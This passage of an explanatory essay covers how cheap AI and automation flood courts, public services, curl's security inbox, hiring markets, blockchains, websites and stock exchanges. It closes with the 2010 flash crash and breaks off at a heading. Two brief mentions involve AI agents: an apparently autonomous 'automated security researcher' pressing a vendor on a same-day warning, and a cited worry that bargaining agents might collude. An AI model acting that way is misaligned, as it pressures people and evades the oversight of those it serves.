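Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before ChatGPT and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable and that filings had been rising since 2021. It offers two rival explanations: household debt and, in 2025, the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf.

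Debt does not explain the figures well. People who fall behind on their debts mostly become defendants, but the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled to 39,167. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the 2025 jump, which was the largest, but not the 2024 jump. The detector raised only one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which is reassuring about its accuracy on human-written legal text.

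Detectable AI text is too rare to explain the whole increase in filings by plaintiffs without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that these plaintiffs' average quarterly filings rose 55 percent after ChatGPT's release, so about 35 percent of recent filings are above the old level. But in the two large categories where the study examined wording, only about 14 percent of freely written complaints showed signs of AI drafting beyond the earlier baseline. The rest of the increase could come from AI use that leaves no trace, such as asking a chatbot whether one has a case, or from other causes.

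Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others, a modest difference in quality. The flagged complaints were no more likely to win, and Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that victories by people without lawyers are still very rare. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, so a few serial litigants can't account for them. Georgetown Law's response objects to calling such people a burden on the courts when AI may be the only legal help they can afford. It adds that a handful of companies bring most predatory debt suits, and that AI-assisted bulk filing by such companies could strain state courts far more.

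### Fewer requests or more capacity

Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible government responses into two strategies, suppressing demand and adding capacity, each with two variants.

| Response | Examples | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, in-person appointments, caps per person | Fast | Shuts out people with good claims |
| Reduce the expected benefit | Narrower eligibility, fines for failed claims | Usually needs legislation | Conflicts with aims such as reducing poverty |
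| Redesign the service | Structured forms, identity checks, payment without an application | Often years | High initial cost, coordination among agencies |
| Use AI in processing | Sorting requests, drafting replies | Already under way for single steps | Legal limits on automated decisions, risk of bias |

Governments had responded explicitly in 56 percent of the cases, usually on a small scale. They added friction in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation on energy.

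A fee can screen claims better than paperwork does. In the example above, a $60 fee would deter Ben, who expects only $50, but Ana and Carla would still apply. This works only if both can spare $60 before they get an answer, and many jurisdictions prohibit fees on welfare applications for that reason or similar ones. Requiring an in-person appointment is worse in this respect, because it brings back the lost hours and is hardest on people who are ill or can't leave work. Fees also have limits as a deterrent. Filings without lawyers nearly doubled in federal courts despite the $405 fee to file a civil suit, though courts can waive the fee for people who can't pay.

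Part of any surge in requests is demand that obstacles used to hold back. Some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain difficult procedures that keep claims down, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. Such a budget would be too small if everyone entitled to the benefit claimed it, even with free processing. Choosing between paying the extra claims and cutting the benefit is a political decision that AI has made harder to avoid but did not create.

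Schmitz and colleagues consider operational collapse unlikely, because friction has contained earlier surges. They worry that governments will choose friction by default, because it will be the only measure available once a surge has begun. They recommend that governments find their most exposed services now, settle which responses are legal, and build digital identity checks, which would let an agency limit requests per person without charging a fee.

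### Security reports to curl

Software projects face a similar problem when outsiders report vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations. For years it paid a bug bounty, a cash reward for each confirmed vulnerability. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that its seven-person security team received three or four reports a week and spent anywhere from hours to several days assessing each.

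Many of the AI-written reports in 2025 were invented, including the crashes they described. The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it explained that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that the invented reports then almost disappeared, while the total number of reports doubled. Around 15 percent of reports now identified real vulnerabilities, as in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

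Better AI tools, more than the end of the bounty, are probably the main reason the quality of reports improved, since developers on 27 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Removing the bounty also didn't reduce the number of reports. Finding a flaw now took so little effort that people would do it unpaid, perhaps for the credit.

Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that by May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026 describes several days with about ten reports each. If each report took only four hours to assess, ten a day would occupy five people full time. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Stenberg notes in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw. These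 duplicates add work but little or no information, and are a clear case of correlated action.

The team can't ignore the reports, because users would remain exposed and some of the developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that even minor vulnerabilities are hard to dismiss, because a reporter can appeal to the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities and have someone else register the flaw. Since October 26 the project has therefore handled all but the most serious reports in public, where volunteers can help but attackers can also read them. The project also limits each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time.

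In November, at the request of one of curl's maintainers, the AI company Anthropic scanned the code and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five. Thirty-six were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned of. Thirteen days later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. One large sender can therefore create a backlog as easily as many small ones, although Stenberg thinks others would have found and reported the same flaws separately.

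The slides also quote an estimate from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the checking and can decide when to stop, whereas a stranger who scans curl pays only for the scan.

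Even so, the harm to maintainers has to be weighed against the benefit to users. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, and a fix protects many people. Big software makers have the staff to act on the reports. In spring 2026, one set of Chrome fixes covered 127 security flaws, up from 30. Small projects are searched with the same tools but may have only a few unpaid people to respond.

Most reporters still appear to be people using AI, but some may be agents acting alone. In September, Solar Designer, the moderator of a security mailing list, reluctantly approved three posts from a self-described "automated security researcher" (*AI slops from Eve*, 2026). The poster complained that a vendor had not responded to a warning supposedly sent that same day.

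### When every application is well written

Academic reviewers have also lost some of the clues they used to spot bad papers. *Flooded Zones Part 1* cites a study of the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42 percent after ChatGPT's release and most now involve some AI writing. It also quotes Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of the preprint server arXiv, who warns that readers often can't spot a worthless AI-written paper even by skimming the full text. arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper contains proof that they didn't check the AI's output, such as invented references. The rule doesn't harm careful authors, but dishonest ones can avoid the ban by checking their references.

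Economists have measured the loss of such a signal most closely in hiring. A tailored cover letter can indicate ability if it is easier for good workers to write than for weak ones, so that only good workers bother. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs. They collected about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. They then used a language model to score how well applications fitted the job description.

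Before ChatGPT, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing their application. After ChatGPT's release, employers valued tailoring far less, and they were right to, because it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half.

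Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing and partly because employers paid less for the weaker workers they got. The simulation measures only the effect of losing the signal, so it leaves out the time employers spend on twice as many applications.

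*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5.8 million bids made over eight months on the same site, which gave some paying members a one-click tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. After its launch, the tool wrote about 17 percent of the letters, and the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 percent. The correlation also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell the two kinds of letter apart, so workers who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit of doing so.

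Total hiring and wages did not measurably change. Employers instead relied more on workers' records on the site, which are harder to fake but which newcomers don't have. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84 percent of the workers who applied had never been hired on the site.

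## Bots that fill shared computing capacity

A computer network often has to process a request before anyone can tell whether it was worth processing, whereas an employer with too many applications can set some aside unread. Trading bots on public blockchains exploit this, and their effect is unusually easy to measure because every transaction leaves a permanent public record. Web crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk, burden websites in a similar way.

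A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check. The network adds transactions in batches called blocks, and each block has room for a limited amount of computing work, measured in units called gas. A sender pays a fee equal to the gas used times the current gas price, which rises when more transactions arrive than fit. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are networks built on top of Ethereum, a large blockchain. They process transactions separately and post summaries to Ethereum, which keeps their fees low, often around a cent.

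### Searching for a profit by sending transactions

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Blockchains host many automated exchanges, each with its own prices. If a user's large purchase raises a token's price to $1.01 on one exchange while another still sells it for $1.00, a bot can buy it on the second and sell it on the first within a single transaction.

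On Ethereum itself, bots can often see pending trades, calculate the profit and send one targeted transaction. Base hides pending trades to protect users from traders jumping ahead of them. By the time a bot sees a user's purchase in a published block, a competitor has usually taken the profit. Many bots therefore send transactions containing a small program that runs while the network is still building the block. The program checks the latest prices on exchanges, sometimes dozens of them, and trades only if it finds a profit. Nobody knows when the next price gap will open, so the bots send these transactions constantly, and nearly all of the transactions end without a trade.

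Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examines one such bot on Base. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from placing transactions at the right point in a block.) A successful trade earned the bot 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. For each success, the bot sent about 350 transactions that failed to find a profit. If that trade was typical and the bot didn't lose money overall, each failure cost at most about three hundredths of a cent. The bot used about 132 million gas per success, including the failures, whereas a simple arbitrage needs about 200,000. Flashbots develops auctions meant to replace this kind of search, so it has an interest in making the waste look bad, but the transactions are public and others have found the same pattern.

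### How many attempts free entry allows

The bots' owners break no network rules, and anyone can run one for the price of a transaction. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts to expect under these conditions.

Suppose users' trades in a block open a price gap worth r, and bots have sent S attempts, which run in random order among the users' trades. The first attempt to run after the gap opens takes the profit. With three attempts, the gap is equally likely to open before all of them, after one, after two or after all three, and the bots miss it only in the last case. With S attempts, they catch it with probability S / (S + 1). All attempts have the same chance, so each earns r / (S + 1) on average. This average is the same if several separate gaps add up to r.

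Each attempt reserves s units of gas at a price of g, so it costs s × g. When the network has spare capacity, g stays at whatever minimum the network sets. Bots keep adding attempts until the expected earnings have fallen to the cost:

r / (S + 1) = s × g, so S = r / (s × g) − 1

This is nearly the same as the earlier draw for a $100 prize, where entry stopped at about 100 attempts of $1 each. The bots spend all their earnings on fees. If the minimum price is close to zero, S becomes very large.

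Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with invented numbers. Users want 1,200 − 6g units of gas, and each attempt reserves 20 units. Each unit of gas that users buy creates price gaps worth 5 on average, or 6,000 in total if they bought all 1,200.

| Minimum gas price | Users' gas | Value of price gaps | Attempts per block | Bots' gas | Bots' share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,080 | 5,400 | 12.5 | 250 | 19% |
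| 40 | 960 | 4,800 | 5 | 100 | 9% |

Doubling the minimum price cuts the bots' gas use by 60 percent and the users' by 11 percent. The network processes 270 fewer units of gas, but the users who leave give up 120 units that they valued at between 20 and 40 each, or about 3,600 in all. If fees count as transfers and arbitrage has no value of its own, the higher price is worthwhile only if each unit costs the network more than about 13 to process. If processing costs almost nothing, the bots would be doing little damage and the higher price would do more harm than good.

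The network's operator doesn't bear the full cost of processing the bots' transactions. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the record has to run and store them too. Etherscan and several other services that make blockchain data searchable announced that they would stop offering free access to Base's data, citing the cost of handling so many transactions.

### Why more capacity is a poor cure

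When blocks are full, the bots also raise the price for everyone else. Suppose the minimum price in the example is 20 and a block has room for 1,080 units, exactly what users want at that price. The bots take about 108 of those units, and users competing for the rest drive the price to 38.

If the network then enlarges the block to 1,330 units, the price falls back to 20 and all 1,080 units of user demand fit. Only 108 of the 250 added units go to users, and bots take the other 142. The bots' share of each addition rises from 41 percent at first to 71 percent just before the block reaches 1,330 units, because a lower price makes more attempts worthwhile. Any space beyond 1,330 units stays empty.

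Flashbots concludes that such bots are now the main limit on how far blockchains can grow. Wang and colleagues are less pessimistic because the bots' share levels off in their model. If the network expands to fit ten times as many users, price gaps are worth ten times as much and support about ten times as many attempts. At a minimum price of 20, the bots' share rises only from 19 percent toward a ceiling of 20 percent as the network grows.

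The leveling off depends on the value of price gaps growing no faster than use of the network. From January 2024 to June 2026, a 1 percent rise in users' trading on Base went with a 1.04 percent rise in arbitrage profit, which fits the assumption. But the Base figure ranged from 0.85 to 2.14 percent in different half-years, and the figure for Arbitrum was 1.46 percent. Leveling off is therefore a reasonable expectation for Base but less certain elsewhere.

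### What happened on Base, Optimism and Arbitrum

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) identified arbitrage bots by their past trades and then counted every transaction those bots sent.

| Network | Bots' share of gas, early 2025 | Share of bots' transactions on exchanges that ended in a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 51% | 6.3% |
| Optimism | 55% | 12% |
| Arbitrum | 7% | 52.6% |

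On Ethereum itself, where fees are higher, 95.8 percent of such transactions ended in a trade. The bots paid 23 percent of all fees on Base and 17 percent on Optimism, far below their share of gas. The median gas price that bots paid on Base was only slightly lower than everyone else's, but some other users paid much more for an early place in the block, which lowered the bots' share of fees.

The share depends on the period and on the definition of a bot. Category Labs, where two of Wang's coauthors work, reports in its summary *Blockspace Under Pressure* that the share was around a quarter on both Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. Wang and colleagues counted only the largest of the contracts (programs stored on the blockchain) that rarely trade.

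In March 2024 an Ethereum upgrade made it much cheaper for networks like Base to post their data, and Base raised its capacity several times afterward. By June 2025 bots on Base used 184 times as much gas as at the time of the upgrade, while everyone else used 11.4 times as much. The bots' low starting level inflates the first number, but they still absorbed about half of the capacity added through early 2025. Flashbots found that they took almost all of the new capacity between November 2024 and February 2025. That period coincided with a boom in memecoins, tokens that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble, and other users' share of the growth recovered when the boom faded.

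On June 18, 2025, Base tried the reverse, cutting its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million gas per block. Over the next 30 days the bots' gas fell by 34 percent and other gas by 24 percent, so the bots' share declined only from 37 to 34 percent. Even that small change may have had other causes. A craze for tokens linked to AI agents was ending at the time, according to *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026). On July 7 Base also introduced Flashblocks, which divided each two-second block into slices of a fifth of a second. The earliest slices had little room, so bot transactions that checked many exchanges no longer fit in them.

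Flashblocks quickly drove out most of the searching bots, but the load on the network took longer to fall. Wu and Öz counted 782 bots that searched widely in this way in the four weeks before Flashblocks, and 157 in the four weeks after. Yet the bots' failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because the average remaining bot sent more than four times as many per week. Before Flashblocks, such attempts had used between a third and nearly half of Base's gas each week. Their share fell clearly only after the second four-week period, to about 15 percent, when a few extremely active bots disappeared or cut back. Limiting the number of bots might therefore achieve little if the remaining ones sent more attempts.

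### A minimum price for gas

Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and then raised it four times. Base's *Configuration Changelog* gives the dates, and Wang and colleagues compared average use before and after each change. Prices are in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency.

| New minimum price | Date | Days compared on each side | Change in bots' gas | Change in other gas |
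|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 gwei | December 4, 2025 | 13 | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 gwei | December 18, 2025 | 36 | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 gwei | January 22, 2026 | 11 | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 gwei | February 2, 2026 | 17 | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 gwei | February 19, 2026 | 9 | −20% | −3% |

Over the whole period, the bots' share of gas fell from 27 percent to about 10 percent, and from March to June 2026 it was mostly below 10 percent. The two increases in the middle coincided with a burst of trading in late January. Solmaz and colleagues had already found that bots on Base send more transactions on days when prices swing more. In the formula, the value of price gaps rose faster than the cost of an attempt.

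Quiet markets in December and early January may also have exaggerated the early falls, but it is hard to attribute the whole decline to them, because the share stayed low for months and other users' gas use hardly fell. Base changed other settings too, including its capacity target, which rose slightly from 60 million to 62.5 million gas per block (The Cryptonomist, 2025).

The minimum price is tiny for a person making one trade but adds up for a bot that fails often. With ether at $2,500, a trade that uses 200,000 gas costs its sender at least a quarter of a cent. The bots that search widely use around 277,000 gas per failure, and in Wu and Öz's data they failed about 192 times for every success. At the same ether price, those failures would cost at least 66 cents per successful trade, which is more than many price gaps are worth. The bots that dropped out tended to have many failures and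 small trades, while some that searched just as widely survived because their trades were large.

Arbitrum is a less encouraging case. It had a minimum price of 0.01 gwei long before Base had any, and it produces a block about every quarter of a second, which leaves less time for price gaps to build up. Both features could explain why bots used so little of its capacity in early 2025. But from September 2025 to April 2026, the bots' share was higher on Arbitrum than on Base on most days. In the 90 days after Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026, bots used 23 percent less gas than in the 90 days before. Other users also used 16 percent less, so the bots' share fell only from 21.5 to 20 percent.

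The right minimum base fee also varies among networks. Base has kept its minimum at 0.005 gwei since February 2026. Optimism's *Set the Minimum Base Fee* recommends a minimum of 100,000 wei (0.0001 gwei), a fiftieth of Base's, for the many other networks that run on the same software. The default is no minimum. In November 2026, Base replaced Flashblocks with full blocks every 0.2 seconds, which may change the bots' behavior again.

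### Hundreds of bots but few owners

Each attempt has almost no effect on others. These counts include hundreds of bots, but each is a contract or an address, and one person can control many. Flashbots traced the profits of the most active contracts on Base in early 2025 to a few collecting addresses. Two operators were responsible for more than 80 percent of the failed searches. Solmaz and colleagues found 50 arbitrage contracts on Base with identical code, which also suggests shared ownership.

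The September 2025 rush looks more like the work of many separate operators. Two new tokens started trading on Base that month, and 464 wide-searching bots appeared and vanished within four weeks, most of them after a single week. They sent 106 million failed attempts, 72 percent of all failed attempts by bots of this kind. In an ordinary week, 30 to 50 such bots sent about 20 million. The newcomers may have had far fewer than 464 owners, but the episode fits the free-entry account.

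Having only a few owners reduces the waste but doesn't end it. In the example with a minimum price of 20, a single owner of all the bots would send only 2.7 attempts per block, because any more would mostly compete with the owner's other attempts. Two rivals would send 6.6 between them, more than half of the 12.5 sent under free entry. Karpoff makes the same point about two fishers racing for the best spot. The free-entry formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the volume of attempts even on a network that a few operators dominate, though those operators probably keep some profit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

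### What arbitrage is worth

A network without any arbitrage would serve its users badly. Arbitrage brings prices on different exchanges together, so a person who trades on only one of them gets roughly the going rate.

The benefit comes almost entirely from successful trades, which need little capacity. From June 2025 to February 2026, successful arbitrages used 1.3 percent of Base's gas and failed attempts used 21 percent. Bots that chose a trade in advance, or checked only the exchanges they meant to use, made 77 percent of the successful arbitrages, and their failures used 1.3 percent of gas. Bots that searched widely made the other 23 percent, and their failures used nearly 20 percent of gas.

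Extra attempts also do little to correct prices faster. In the example, five attempts catch a price gap within the same block 83 percent of the time, and 12.5 attempts catch it 93 percent of the time. A gap that remains can be closed in the next block, which on Base in 2025 came at most two seconds later. The bots compete over who gets the profit, much as high-speed traders do on stock exchanges, and users gain little from a slightly faster correction.

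Wide searching may be more useful in new markets. When the two tokens appeared in September, bots that searched widely did much of the arbitrage in them. Once the trading routes were well known, bots that planned their trades took over much of it. A rule that made searching impossible could leave prices in new markets out of line for longer. A moderate minimum price would still allow searches that are likely to find something valuable.

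Network operators have mixed incentives to stop the bots, because bots pay fees even when their attempts fail. Before Base introduced Flashblocks, failed attempts accounted for more than 60 percent of the extra fees that arbitrage bots paid there for better places in the block. Wang and colleagues report that Base cited spam when it announced a higher minimum fee, but Base's technical documents describe the higher minimum as a way to shorten the bidding for those places.

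### Web crawlers

Unlike a blockchain, which charges for every request, most websites serve requests for free. A crawler may copy pages to build a search index, train an AI model or answer one user's question. Its operator gets the content, and the site pays to deliver it. Human readers cost the site money too, but some subscribe, donate or look at advertisements.

Suppose a site has 50,000 pages of two megabytes each and pays 10 cents per gigabyte to send them. One complete copy costs the site $10, an amount few owners would dispute. If 1,000 crawlers each take a complete copy every month, the monthly bill is $10,000. Nearly all of this is duplication, since the crawlers could have shared one copy. The real bill could be higher, because crawlers also request obscure pages, which the server must build from scratch, while sites keep ready-made copies of popular ones.

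Sites can publish a file of instructions asking crawlers to stay away, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. Sites can also block network addresses that send many requests, which sometimes shuts out an office or a university whose members share an address. Requiring a login keeps out casual readers along with the crawlers. Another defense makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before the page loads. If the site in the example has a million human visits a month and the puzzle takes two seconds, its readers spend 556 hours a month waiting. At $18 an hour, that time is worth $10,000, as much as the crawlers cost the site.

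A charge per page, often called pay-per-crawl, would spare the readers. In the example, a fiftieth of a cent would cover the cost of delivery, and operators who had little use for the pages would stop crawling them. This is the same idea as a minimum gas price, but it is harder to carry out. A blockchain collects its fee from everyone without having to identify bots. A website that charges only crawlers has to tell them apart from people, and a crawler that passes for a person doesn't pay.

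By 2026, AI companies had agreed to pay mostly for content, not for the cost of delivering it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies as of April 2026. One of the largest, between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp, was reportedly worth over $250 million. Other publishers, including the *New York Times*, have sued instead. Licensing and suing both make sense for a large publisher facing a large AI developer, but a hobbyist with $10 at stake would spend more than that on negotiating.

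Jurcys and Fenwick propose that an AI agent acting for the author bargain with an agent acting for whoever wants the work. Automated bargaining could make very small payments practical, but they think the agents might also miscoordinate or collude, and want institutions to supervise them. The bargaining also would not bind anyone who takes the work without asking. A site can find and sue a big company that copies everything, but it has little hope of recovering a fraction of a cent from each of a million AI agents that open a few pages for their users.

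## High-speed trading: the race for milliseconds and the crash of May 2010

Firms on stock and futures exchanges chase the same kind of profit as arbitrage bots on Base, but they compete by being faster rather than mainly by sending more attempts. They have spent heavily on cables, radio links and custom hardware to gain a few millionths of a second. High-speed traders were also central to the crash of May 6, 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and recovered most of the loss in under half an hour.

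### Outdated quotes

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01. The difference, called the spread, is what people pay to trade immediately, since anyone who buys a share and sells it right away loses 2 cents. When two offers are at the same price, the earlier one trades first.

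Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that buy from one investor, sell to the next and earn the spread. Their main risk is that the price moves before they can update their offers. If stock index futures jump in Chicago and the share is suddenly worth $100.05, the offer to sell at $100.01 is out of date, and whoever accepts it gains 4 cents. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so even if all the firms see the news at the same instant, only one can be first. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms, it has a one in ten chance of canceling before another firm buys.

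Traders call this latency arbitrage, latency being another word for delay. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame it on the rule that exchanges process orders one by one, and their model shows who pays. Suppose investors trade a share with the market maker 100 times an hour and pay half the spread, h cents, each time. Ten times an hour the share's value jumps by 5 cents, and the firm that catches the outdated offer gains 5 − h cents. With N equally fast firms, the hourly profits are

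market maker: 100h − 10(5 − h)(N − 1)/N

each of the others: 10(5 − h)/N

Any firm can take either role, so the spread settles where the two profits are equal. That happens when 100h = 10(5 − h), or h is about 0.45 cents. Investors then pay 45 cents an hour, which the N firms divide among themselves. The equation doesn't include the number of firms, so extra firms shrink each firm's share without narrowing the spread or increasing the total. If a fast system costs 5 cents an hour to run, about nine firms can break even, and together they spend everything investors pay them on speed, which is another case of rent dissipation.

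### Faster every year for the same prize

Budish and colleagues compared S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, with SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the same index and trades near New York. The two prices move almost identically over an hour but hardly move together over a millisecond, so small gaps keep opening however fast the traders are. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the profit from trading on a gap stayed about the same. Trading on gaps between this one pair was worth about $75 million a year.

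In 2010 a company finished a cable costing around $300 million that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Suppose five equally fast firms share the $75 million, or $15 million each, and a place on the new cable costs $10 million a year. The first firm to sign up could take nearly the whole prize, so the other four have to sign up as well. Each then wins $15 million as before but keeps only $5 million. A firm that gave up its place would lose every race. Together the firms spend $50 million a year on the cable, and the only public benefit is that New York prices catch up with Chicago a millisecond or two sooner.

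### The races in London

Ordinary exchange data include trades and standing offers but leave out failed attempts to trade, so researchers could see who had traded on an outdated quote but not whether anyone else had tried. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) solved this in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* by using the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which Britain's financial regulator obtained under its legal powers. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages for the shares of the 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, including the exchange's replies to firms whose attempts came too late.

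They define a race as at least two participants acting on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side, at practically the same time, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner reached the exchange slightly after the loser but got ahead because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

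Races made up 22 percent of trading volume in those stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of them the winner would have lost money if the trade were valued one second later. Together, the prizes came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading outside the races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid a little over 3 basis points to trade immediately, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make immediate trading 17 percent cheaper, assuming competition forced market makers to pass on the savings.

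They estimate that winning these races is worth £60 million a year for British shares and about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one country. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race, and excludes futures, currencies and bonds.

Investors lose what the racers win in these races, so the externality ratio is about 1 before subtracting what the racers spend on speed, compared with Rao and Reiley's estimate of 100 for spam. The waste is the part of the $5 billion spent on being first, which is probably less than the whole because new firms cannot easily enter. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and made 87 percent of the losing attempts. They did about 80 percent of the taking but supplied only 42 percent of the offers taken, so much of the money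 flowed to them from slower market makers. The individual gains are as modest as a spammer's, but a few large firms collect most of them.

Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing human dealers with computers clearly lowered the cost of trading for investors. A program can watch thousands of stocks and adjust its offers immediately, so it can afford a narrower spread than a person could. According to the research they cite, though, most of the saving came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms still measured their speed in milliseconds at best. Investors seem to have gained a great deal from automation and much less, if anything, from later speed gains measured in millionths of a second.

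### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and treat them as simultaneous. It would then carry out all the trades at the single price that best matches buyers with sellers.

In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the $100.01 offer before the auction. If it didn't, rival buyers would have to outbid each other rather than arrive first, which would push the price close to $100.05 and leave almost no profit. A firm a tenth of a millisecond faster than the rest would have an advantage only when news broke in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, that would be one piece of news in a thousand.

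A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter to someone buying shares for retirement, but it exposes arbitrage firms to the risk that one half of a trade will go through without the other. If only one exchange held auctions, these firms would face this risk whenever they traded there. Taiwan's stock exchange used to hold auctions every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in March 2020, so there is evidently demand for immediate trading.

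A bigger obstacle is that no exchange has much reason to go first. The Cato Institute notes the usual explanation, that exchanges earn most of their revenue by renting traders space for computers next to the exchanges' own, and this space would lose much of its value if speed stopped mattering. Cato puts more weight on regulation, because an American exchange would have to pay considerable costs to get approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and its rivals could then copy the approved design for free.

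In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, Budish and colleagues argued that auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely. Market makers who don't fear being caught with outdated prices can post larger offers. The exchange's computers would also have time to process bursts of messages, which have to wait in line in a continuous market.

### A seller that followed the volume

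The flash crash of May 6, 2010 started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. Each contract then represented about $50,000 of stock, and its price usually moved before share prices did. The market had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. According to the two regulators' staff findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the company's software aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

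Following the volume sounds cautious, because the program sells little when the market is quiet. The trouble is that volume also rises when traders merely pass contracts among themselves. Suppose other people trade V contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands another k times between fast traders. The program's sales per minute then settle at

0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

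If V is 20,000 and nobody resells, the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract it sells about 3,900, and with nine it sells 18,000, even though no additional investors want to buy.

These numbers are only an illustration, but fast traders did resell many contracts during the crash. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. At nine percent of volume, those trades could add more than 2,400 contracts to the program's next sales.

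By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected that the next automatic sales would push the price down too far and stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. The market reopened with a single-price auction, much like those that Budish and colleagues propose holding all day. Prices steadied, and the E-mini was back at its earlier level by about 3 p.m.

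Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 a minute later. Many of the sales came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a price fell below a set level. Each instruction was a sensible precaution, but the falling market triggered them together. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

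### Sixteen fast traders behaving normally

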